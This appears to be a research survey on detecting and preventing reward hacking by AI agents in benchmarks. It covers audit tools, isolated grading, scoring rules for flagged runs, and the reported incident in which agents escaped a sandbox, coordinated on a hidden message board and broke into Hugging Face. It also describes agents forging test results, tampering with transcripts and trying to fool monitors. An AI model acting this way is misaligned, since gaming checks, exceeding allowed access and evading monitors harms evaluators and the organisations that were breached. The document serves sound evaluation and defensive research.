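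| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no open route | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, open route | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield returned a verdict on 126 of 144 cells. Of those verdicts, 121 were correct, which is 96% of the verdicts and 84% of all cells. Withholding a verdict is better than guessing, but a person still has to resolve the 18 inconclusive runs.

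None of the 60 exploits tested was labelled Checked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% of exploits receiving that label. The two exploits that BenchShield missed were labelled VectorExposed, so a reader would be alerted to a problem with the task but would wrongly clear the agent.

The test runs were more controlled than those in an ordinary evaluation. The honest runs with no open route executed the task's reference solution in a stricter mode of the system. The exploit runs replayed tool calls from the corpus. Only the honest runs with an open route used a live agent, and the researchers guided it to keep it honest. All three false accusations came from this group, so the error rate for live agents may be higher than the overall rate.

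If 50 in 1,000 runs contained exploits, as in the earlier scanner example, BenchShield would catch about 42 of them at the rates in the table and wrongly report an AgentViolation in 57 of the 950 honest runs. Only 42% of its AgentViolation verdicts would be correct. The false-positive rate is uncertain, because three errors in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%. A person should therefore review an AgentViolation before anyone publishes it as a finding.

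### Can a transcript be worse than a coin toss?

The researchers also gave a language model only the task, the transcript and the score, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The model was right 36% of the time. *BenchShield* concludes that transcripts alone don't contain enough information to detect reward hacking reliably, but the 36% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion.

If the transcripts contained no useful signal, a model should be right about half the time on a balanced sample. This model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Those rates fit a sample of 40 hacks and 40 honest runs, with 26 hacks missed and 25 honest runs flagged, or 29 right answers out of 80. Guessing would score that low only about once in a hundred tries, and reversing every answer would have given 64% accuracy.

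Something other than a lack of information must have pushed the answers in the wrong direction. The model may have used a different definition from the annotators, who counted failed attempts as reward hacking. The sample may also have contained many misleading cases. It came from 26 tasks, but the researchers don't explain how they chose the runs.

The 36% and 96% figures also aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different samples and BenchShield could withhold a verdict, while the transcript reader had to give one every time.

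Other studies have had much better results with transcripts. METR's monitors, described earlier, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from several public datasets and tested six models as detectors. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962 and was right more than 93% of the time. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long runs with tools than on the others. That is a serious weakness for benchmark audits, but the models' accuracy on those two datasets was still far above 36%.

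In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), Bercovich, Segal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate runs on command-line tasks. The AUROC was 0.97 with the agent's reasoning included and 0.92 with only its actions and their results. At a 5% false-alarm rate, removing the reasoning cut the share of hacks caught from 82% to 44%. The researchers had told the agents to look for ways to pass without doing the task, so these hacks may be more blatant than spontaneous ones.

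Transcripts therefore contain a useful signal, but it is still unclear how much host-side records add. A fair test would have the same detector judge the same runs with and without those records.

### More evidence doesn't always help

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) ran a small test of this kind. Agents had to match customer orders with delivery records, and their visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. They could raise this score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. To label a run, Kezendirane replayed it, undid the manipulation and recalculated the score. Kezendirane counted the manipulation as successful only if undoing it lowered the score.

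Models then judged 60 runs from the host's log of actions, with or without a structured summary of what each action had changed. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 13 of 14 exploits with the summary and 10 without it, but the summary also raised the number of honest failures it flagged from 10 of 35 to 20. With another prompt, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 exploits with the summary and 11 without it. Two fixed rules applied to the log caught all 14 exploits, with one false alarm.

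The rules flagged none of 25 further scripted runs that used an exploit no rule covered. In these runs, the agent added extra orders to the list and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but also flagged none of the runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The small model flagged all 25 but gave false reasons, such as that orders had been removed. Kezendirane used one artificial task and weak agents, so the rates may not carry over to other benchmarks.

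This matters for BenchShield because its structural check is also rule-based. The check returns Inconclusive when it encounters a relevant event it doesn't recognise, which is safer than clearing the run. But adding an order is a permitted action with an unexpected effect on the score. A system like BenchShield would have to rely on its model auditors to detect that effect, and Gemini's results suggest that they might describe it without flagging it as a problem.

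An evaluator can also combine records after a run has finished. HackDetect does this with the benchmark's rules, the transcript, the submission and the score record. A language model must cite the exact place in these records that supports each step of its judgement, and software rejects citations of things that don't exist. Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 53 hand-labelled runs on science questions. It flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied the solution from the source paper, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the solution itself. Nearly three-quarters of the runs involved copying, which makes HackDetect's precision higher than it would be if copying were rarer.

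Such an audit depends on which records the evaluator kept. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that removing screenshots from the evidence changed 12 verdicts by one judging model and 13 by another. Without screenshots, the judges also recognised only about half as many of the correct solutions that the benchmark had wrongly rejected.

### Costs and blind spots

BenchShield's structural verdict takes less than two minutes and requires no language model. The software can recalculate it from the saved evidence without running the agent again. The full audit, which adds model auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run. One pass through a 500-task benchmark would cost $2,500 to $5,000, and ten passes to measure random variation would cost $25,000 to $50,000. An evaluator could save money by running only the structural check on most runs, but would then miss cases like the weightless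 robot. Shortcuts that break I7 were also among the most common in the Terminal-Bench 3 part of the corpus.

BenchShield's record of the agent's actions is weaker than the term "infrastructure-side evidence" suggests. The agent's commands and file edits happen inside the container, where the recorder at the boundary can't observe them. BenchShield reconstructs them from the stream of tool calls by parsing the text of each command, and it withholds a clean verdict when it can't interpret one. Because it relies on this text, it may miss files that a script opens, as any tool-call log may. It also misses raw socket connections, which a program opens directly without a recognisable download command. A kernel recorder on the host could cover both gaps. The evidence about the grading is stronger, because the harness itself handles the submission, the grader's inputs and the score.

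The semantic labels add another source of error. All the auditors in the test used the same model, Claude Opus 5, so they may make the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a model to interpret actions makes the results less repeatable, and that a bug in the checking software could produce a false Checked. *EnvOS* describes how to look for errors of this kind by giving the evaluation software deliberately corrupted evidence and counting how often the software accepts it.

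## Would stronger isolation make monitoring unnecessary?

Auditing every run costs money, and audits still contain mistakes. If agents had no route to the answers or the grading, there would be less to audit. The tool BenchJack, an alternative to *BenchShield* for finding such routes, comes from researchers who argue for this kind of prevention. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* argues that a monitor can find a flaw only after an agent has exploited it, adds to the cost of each run, and may miss the exploit anyway. The paper calls for benchmarks that are secure by design.

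### How far patching goes

BenchJack uses a coding agent, Claude Code, to attack a benchmark in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks. It then searches the code for eight recurring types of flaw, such as answers stored where an agent can read them. Finally, it writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any task. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way and may use only information and actions available to an agent during a real evaluation.

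The researchers tried BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, but passed fewer than 90% of the tasks on the tenth, AgentBench. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A single flaw was enough to get a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator runs the tests in a container that includes the agent's patch and accepts the results reported there, even though a file in the patch can change them.

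These scores measure exposure, and don't show that the agents on public leaderboards used any of these routes.

A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. After one round, the original exploits almost never worked, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks' design, because the agent and grader share an environment and patching one exploit doesn't separate them.

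Three rounds of attack and repair worked better on AgentBench, SWE-Bench Pro, WebArena (web navigation) and OSWorld (desktop tasks), whose original designs were safer. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but some may remain. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

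### Keeping the verdict away from the agent's code

Moving the grader to another environment is harder than it sounds, because the grader usually has to run the agent's code, and that code can interfere with the tests. SplitBench, which *Who Grades the Agent?* presented in November 2026, gets round this by separating the program that runs the code from the one that judges the results. Grading has four steps:

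1. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed in the directories meant for its work. Altered system tools and programs still running stay behind.
2. SplitBench adds these files to a fresh copy of the original environment. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets its own copy.
3. A small program called the adapter runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs. The adapter has no expected answers and makes no judgement.
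4. A trusted component outside that environment, the Oracle, compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides whether the agent passed.

In one task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` gives `"ace"`. The adapter receives the expression and returns whatever the modified language produces. The expected value never enters the environment where the agent's code runs. That code could take over the environment and report that every test passed, but the report would have no effect. To pass, the code has to return the right values, which on a well-tested task requires solving the problem.

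The researchers had AI agents convert existing tasks to this design, with one agent rewriting the grading and another looking for ways to break it. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long programming tasks. Fourteen of the other 22 didn't fit the design, for example because they required leaving a service running or meeting a speed target.

Conversion cost a median of about $10 per task and about $3,000 in total, excluding some coordination and later corrections. BenchShield's full audit costs $5 to $10 per run, so auditing one pass through 180 tasks would cost $900 to $1,800. Conversion therefore costs about as much as auditing two or three passes, but the evaluator pays for it only once.

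To check that conversion hadn't changed what counts as a pass, the researchers graded the same work with both SplitBench and the original graders. The results agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In 12 others, the agent had changed or added test files, which only the original grader used. In the last, the code behaved differently from one run to the next. None of the disagreements came from an error in SplitBench or a conversion.

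### What still got through

The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a pass on each converted task without solving it. In the harder test for SplitBench, the attacker could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 of 180 attempts, and the model's own safeguards stopped the rest. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168, or 75%. The other 42 passed for these reasons:

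| Why the attack passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 33 |
| The attacker used answers that were already public | 5 |
| The attacker's code faked the required behaviour | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

One task with weak tests is to find the number of tokens in a dataset. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Moving the grader elsewhere can't prevent this, because the grader runs exactly as its developers wrote it.

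The researchers ran a second set of attacks in which the attacker hadn't seen the grading code. Across both sets, they found weak tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks, or nearly one in five. There may be more, because the attacker had at most two attempts at each task.

The zero in the last row is good evidence that an agent can't easily forge a verdict, but it is little evidence of how secure the sandbox is, because the attacker had instructions not to escape its container, attack the network components or gain extra privileges. SplitBench also makes an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, it accepts these tests' results as the original test software reports them, and the agent's code could forge those results.

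In one of the three faked cases, the agent had to make a library reject certain unsafe inputs. Instead of fixing the library, it took over the adapter and made it report the rejections. The Oracle received the correct values but no information about how the code had produced them. A reviewer could see the takeover code in both the transcript and the saved files.

### Six isolation mechanisms compared

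*BenchShield* estimates how much cheating ordinary isolation would prevent. Its corpus contains 419 exploits from 178 task packages. For each of six mechanisms, the researchers worked out which exploits that mechanism alone would have made impossible. A mechanism counted as protecting a package on one of the seven conditions only if it stopped every exploit in the package that broke that condition.

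| Mechanism | Exposed packages it would protect |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for grading | 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the same benefit on observation |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Making task files read-only | A third on authority |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | 2% |
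| Blocking the network | 2% |

A separate grading environment is clearly the best of the six mechanisms, and it needs no language model. Blocking the network has a low figure because most exploits in the corpus used local files, but blocking GitHub made a large difference on SWE-Bench Pro, as described earlier. The researchers reasoned about past exploits and did not run the agents again. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another, so the percentages probably overstate how much cheating each mechanism would prevent.

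None of the six helped with failure handling, where a crash counts as a pass, or with semantic adequacy, where the grader accepts something that doesn't accomplish the task. Evaluators can fix failure handling without monitoring agents. SplitBench, for example, counts crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs as failures. There is no equally simple rule for semantic adequacy. The downloaded billing labels and the invalid Lean proof described in the previous section both scored 1.00, although both tasks already had a separate grading environment.

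### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where agents must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Many could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

OpenAI's technical report, published that August, traces the misuse of this service to training runs in May. Without exploiting a vulnerability, agents left notes for one another in Artifactory using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to install packages. Restricting which services agents could contact would not have prevented this, because Artifactory was allowed. SplitBench has the same limitation, since its network filter controls which sites an agent can reach but not what the agent does there.

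Agents later used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

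Isolation had given some agents a reason to look for a way out. The first agent to probe Artifactory in May needed online files for a spreadsheet task but couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. ExploitGym also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Finding and removing impossible tasks, as the τ-Bench audit did, might have reduced the pressure to cheat.

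OpenAI's monitoring detected some of this activity. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline and closed the routes it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new message board the next day.

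OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. Detection was only part of the failure, since staff had seen the message board and let the run continue.

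Wijk and colleagues later learned much more about why the agents acted as they did from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and the contents of the message board. They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate ExploitGym's secret flags, so keeping the flags in a protected place no longer mattered. But the agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

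According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report emphasises the agents' search for solutions. The agents may have wanted both, but no one could have inferred either motive from the scores. Wijk and colleagues' account is also limited, because they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, even though they say it is often unreliable, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

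### When an agent can reach the monitor

Isolation and monitoring may depend on the same machine. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. If a recorder runs on the same machine, an agent with that access could turn it off or change the recorder's logs.

This makes it risky to count isolation and monitoring as two separate protections. Suppose, for illustration, that agents break out in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 10% of break-outs. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of runs contain an undetected break-out. If the weakness that lets an agent out also lets it disable the monitor, the figure could be as high as 1%. This difference shows why OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, and advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls.

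Sending each record elsewhere immediately reduces the risk, as it does for a scaffold's session files, but here the records must go to a machine other than the host. An agent that later takes over the host could stop new records but not erase those already sent, and the sudden gap would be a warning. Records kept by another organisation can also help. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement partly by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

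Another weakness of transcripts is that the agent writes much of their content. Even if the harness protects the file from editing, it can still record something misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts. Some managed to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. This happened in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. All the evaluated transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the figure doesn't apply to agents in general.

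OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may be compatible, because a log can accurately record the command an agent sent even if the agent has changed what that command does. A system-call record from outside the sandbox could show what the command actually did.

For this reason, SplitBench treats the harness's transcript as untrusted and has a trusted component record every request to the model, which gives a reviewer a reliable copy of the exchange. But an agent may still write text to mislead a model that reads the transcript. OpenAI found that its agents had printed output intended to deceive automated graders, but it found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

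### Can better benchmarks replace log analysis?

Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a properly built benchmark wouldn't need log analysis. But they argue that as tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define, even the most careful evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

However, a benchmark's developers don't have to foresee every shortcut. They can have other agents attack the benchmark, then fix what those agents find before anyone reports a score. BenchJack and the SplitBench study both show this works. This approach would have caught the token-counting task, for example, without anyone reading the transcript of a scored run.

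But the attackers in such a test have a limited budget, and the agents that later take the benchmark may be more capable. Even a careful process can easily miss a flaw. In one converted task in the SplitBench study, a comment in the grading code revealed the expected answer. A reviewing agent had approved the conversion, and nobody noticed the error until the attacker used it. Prevention can therefore make shortcuts much rarer, but log analysis is still needed to find the ones that the developers and their attackers missed.

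Isolation also doesn't correct scores that are too low because a model refused the task or the answer key was wrong, and it can cause new failures. SplitBench rejected seven submissions because they contained symbolic links (pointers to other files), which two conversions wrongly disallowed. It also turns off the model provider's web search and discards software that the agent installed outside the task's directories. An evaluator who looks only at the scores can't distinguish failures caused by these restrictions from failures of ability.

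When isolation does work, a larger share of the scanner's alarms are false. In the earlier example, 5% of 1,000 runs contained a violation, and the scanner with GPT-5.4's accuracy raised about four false alarms for each violation it found. If better isolation cut the violation rate to 1%, the same scanner would find 7 violations and raise about 158 false alarms, or about 23 for each violation found. It would miss only 3 violations instead of 15, but people would still have to check almost as many flagged runs.

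## What should happen to a score when a run is flagged?

After people have checked the flagged runs, the evaluator still has to decide whether to count each flagged pass as a failure, discard the run, or let the pass stand.

### Three rules for the same 100 runs

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and an audit flags 12 of those passes for using a shortcut. A reviewer then clears three of the 12.

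| Rule | Score before review | Score after review |
|---|---|---|
| Count flagged passes as failures | 48% (48 of 100) | 51% (51 of 100) |
| Discard flagged runs | 54.5% (48 of 88) | 56% (51 of 91) |
| Let flagged passes stand | 60% (60 of 100) | 60% (60 of 100) |

The rules make different assumptions about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Before the review, 12 runs are flagged. If the agent would have passed a share q of them without shortcuts, its score would be (48 + 12q)%. Counting the flagged passes as failures assumes q is 0, and letting them stand assumes q is 1. Discarding the runs assumes the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the other 88, so q is 48/88, or about 0.545.

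That middle assumption often makes the score too high. In Gui's experiment, agents looked for leaked fixes mostly on the harder tasks, where they would have passed less often than usual. But assuming q is 0 can make the score too low. The model that copied 351 fixes on SWE-Bench Pro still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%, with GitHub blocked. With that value of q, the score in the example would be about 56%. An evaluator who can close the route and rerun the flagged tasks can estimate q instead of assuming it.

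The value of q matters only if the score is meant to estimate what the agent could do without the shortcut. 48% is the right score for a claim about how often the agent solved tasks within the rules, and 60% is right for a claim about what it achieved with the access it had. Discarding flagged runs is harder to match to a claim, because the agent's behaviour determines which runs remain. Two agents that took shortcuts on different tasks would be scored on different sets of tasks.

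The evaluator also has to decide whether to discard runs in which the agent tried a shortcut but still failed. Suppose this happened in eight of the agent's 40 failed runs. Discarding only the 12 flagged passes gives 48 of 88, or 54.5%, but discarding all 20 flagged runs gives 48 of 80, or 60%, the same score as counting every pass.

Some flagged passes should stand because the shortcut didn't affect the result. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) calls the link between what the agent acquired and the scored result "success provenance". The rubric that Shao and colleagues use also has a category for partial effects, where the agent gamed only some of a task's separately scored parts. An evaluator could then withhold credit for those parts alone.

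### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

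| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the 100-run example, the choice of rule can change the score by at most 12 percentage points, because only 12 passes are in dispute. A time horizon has no such limit. It depends on the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half, so a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The third estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

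METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this gives Sol a score of 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheating attempts counted as successes, Sol would appear to be far ahead of Opus 4.6. The ranking therefore depends on the scoring rule, and it may also depend on the instructions, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

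METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

### Disqualification in PaperBench and PostTrainBench

Two benchmarks disqualify runs that break their rules. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Agents may browse the web but may not use a paper's original code or other online replications. A simple monitor searches the logs for forbidden web addresses, people review the matches, and a confirmed violation sets the score to zero. This happened in 10 of 646 runs.

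Ten zeros hardly affect an average over 646 runs, but they could matter for one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main experiment, averaged 21.0% over 60 runs. If all ten disqualified runs had been among those 60, discarding them rather than scoring them zero would have raised its average to 25.2%. PaperBench normally gives partial marks, so a zero also removes credit for any work the agent did honestly.

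The other benchmark, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test. The agent may not train on the test's questions or substitute a different model. A judging agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex examines the code from each run. If it detects a violation, the run receives the score of the untrained model.

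This rule assumes that the agent would have made no improvement without the violation. That seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 12 flags in 84 runs but still had the highest average score, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and no flags. If Opus's flagged runs beat the untrained models, a more lenient rule would have widened its lead.

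Some violations may have been accidental. One test's public dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise this. The score is inflated whether or not the agent intended it, so correcting the score is reasonable even if calling the agent a cheat is not. The right response is less certain when the judge can't confirm that training and test data overlap. The judge's instructions disallow unclear overlap, which puts the burden of proof on the agent. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may produce both false positives and false negatives.

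### Should a flag change the score automatically?

PostTrainBench lets its judge's finding determine the score. *Who Grades the Agent?* argues against this for SplitBench, where a trusted grader decides the verdict from the outputs of the agent's code alone. An agent can fool a monitor through what it writes in its transcript, so the paper would have people weigh any findings about the agent's methods and would not let those findings alter a pass or fail on their own.

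A monitor that can change scores is in effect part of the grader, so the agent has a reason to deceive it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days looking for ways to fool a transcript check they only believed existed. Automatic rescoring also makes clean passing runs fail when the monitor flags them by mistake. In the earlier scanner example, where 19% of flags were right, it would have penalised more than four clean runs for every one with a violation.

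Automatic rules apply equally to every model, cost little, and give evaluators no chance to excuse a model they favour. Human review can be slow and inconsistent, and the reviewer may know how a decision would affect the ranking.

In PaperBench's procedure, people decide whether a violation occurred but the penalty is fixed, which keeps some of the benefits of both approaches. An evaluator could improve on this by hiding the model's name from the reviewer. The more a flag depends on interpretation, the more it needs human review. Software can check whether a protected test file's hash has changed, but people may disagree about whether an agent's training data looks too much like the test.

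*Who Grades the Agent?* leaves open how an evaluator should use audit findings while keeping the verdict independent of what the agent writes. One answer is to leave the score unchanged and publish the findings next to it.

### A trust report beside an unchanged score

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, took this approach in October 2026. Their system makes four checks on a recorded score:

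- It reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output to see whether the result is the same.
- It traces each value in the answer to a command the agent ran, an input it read, or text it typed by hand. A correct value with no computation behind it counts against the run, unless the task allowed a direct answer.
- It compares the agent's final claim of success with the result of the rerun grading.
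- It runs the agent five times on the same task to see whether the result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

Language models help label the evidence by a majority vote of three, but fixed rules determine the verdicts. A pass counts as trusted only if it clears all four checks.

The researchers tested the system on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five agents on each. The table shows how many recorded passes failed each check. Some failed more than one.

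| Result | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun grading did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not shown to be earned | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim by the agent | 7 | 12 |
| Result changed band over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The trusted share is best read as the proportion of passes with complete and favourable evidence. It isn't a corrected score, and the remaining passes aren't all cheating. On Terminal-Bench, instability was by far the most common problem, and an agent that honestly passes a task four times out of five fails the stability check. Missing evidence also counts against a pass. For example, the first row includes passes on tasks whose grader the researchers couldn't rerun offline.

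The instability figures are uncertain. In one set of repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a second set, which used 50 of those tasks, they changed on 46.0%. Another five runs could therefore give a noticeably different trusted share.

The check on answer values is more reliable within its scope. People examined all 63 runs of Agents' Last Exam in which it had found unearned answers by Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they agreed with every finding. To test for misses, the researchers planted correct answers in runs that the system had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs when no computation accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written the planted value. The check would therefore usually miss an invented number that an agent puts into a program and prints.

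Leaving the score unchanged lets readers apply their own rule for flagged runs, and a mistaken verdict doesn't alter the original record. But if a leaderboard still ranks agents by that score, most of its readers would see the uncorrected result. The trust report helps only if the leaderboard displays it as prominently as the score.

### What a report should disclose

A report should state its rule for flagged runs, and the evaluator should choose that rule before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the score they prefer. Publishing the score under all three rules takes almost no extra work once the runs have been flagged. If the three scores are close, the choice of rule hardly matters, and if they are as far apart as METR's, readers know not to rely on any of them.

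Reports should give the flag rate with the number of runs checked and separate counts for passes and failures. They should also separate confirmed flags from unreviewed ones. The flag rate could fall because models have learned to evade detection. METR warns that this may be the explanation if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies.

Readers also need to know how accurate the scanner and the reviewers were. In the 100-run example, the reviewer confirmed nine flags. If the scanner finds 70% of violations, as GPT-5.4 did for access to ground truth, there would be about 13 in total. Around four of the 51 remaining passes would also depend on a shortcut, and the score under the strictest rule would be about 47% instead of 51%. This correction is rough because the scanner's sensitivity may differ on another benchmark.

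The report can also state how strong the evidence is for each flag. Shao and colleagues score it from 0 to 1, where 1 means direct evidence with no plausible innocent explanation. Evidence that fits a legitimate solution equally well scores 0.5 to 0.7.

The report should also include runs without a verdict, with the reason for each. Suppose the reviewer of the 12 flags had cleared three, confirmed seven and been unable to settle two. If confirmed shortcuts counted as failures, the score would be between 51% and 53%, depending on how the two unsettled runs were counted. *AgentEval* (2026) describes such bounds, and labels that allow for an undecided result, as established tools.

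The bounds on the rate of unearned answers can be wide. Sediqin and colleagues found unearned answers in 25 of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 97 runs on Agents' Last Exam, but had no verdict for another 28. Counting none of those 28 as unearned gives a rate of 25.8%, and counting all of them gives 54.6%. Leaving them out gives 36.2%, but that is safe only if they resemble the other runs, which the researchers consider unlikely.

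The test with and without screenshots showed that a missing record can change a verdict as well as prevent one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* therefore recommends releasing actions, observations, screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and changes to the environment with the score. It also recommends that evaluators disclose the versions of the operating system, applications and scaffold, and what outside information the agent was allowed to retrieve.

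Benchmark developers have often disclosed much less. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten benchmarks. For eight of them, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation, and none of the ten met every reporting criterion.

### Publishing the transcripts

Outsiders who have the transcripts can check the flags and apply a different rule. Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing logs with their results. Mohl and colleagues published their scanners and a dataset of transcripts from 11 evaluations. Sediqin and colleagues used runs from the public leaderboard for their Terminal-Bench audit, so they could test five agents without running them, but they had no control over the scaffolds or settings.

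Publishing transcripts can damage the benchmark, because a transcript of a successful run often contains a working solution that later agents may find online or learn in training. In the SplitBench study, 12 attacks passed only because the attacker used answers that were already public. Encrypting the files gives limited protection, since Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answers. *Who Grades the Agent?* concludes that a benchmark that needs protection from this must keep its test inputs unpublished. PaperBench keeps a separate set of papers for internal use. An evaluator with both public and private tasks can release transcripts for the public ones and publish only totals for the rest, or withhold a task's transcripts until the task is retired.

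Transcripts can also expose private information, passwords and access keys. Benchmarks such as τ-Bench use fictional customers, but an agent that browses the web may copy real people's details into its log. PaperBench gives agents a key to an OpenAI account loaded with $1,000, and any command that prints the key would put it in the transcript. The evaluator can remove such material before publication, but should mark each removal so that a later auditor doesn't mistake the gap for something the agent did or failed to do.

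Trade secrets are harder to handle because the developer, not the evaluator, decides what is confidential. One solution for raw reasoning traces is gated access, described earlier, which lets only approved outsiders see them. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the traces under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

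METR understood that this review was only meant to protect confidential information, and says it didn't change any of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR cautions the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A stronger agreement would let the developer remove specified secrets but not conclusions, and would require the report to state how much was removed.

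Even when the transcripts have to stay private, evaluators can publish the rule for flagged runs, the flag rate, the reviewers' accuracy and the number of undecided runs, because these contain no answers or personal details.
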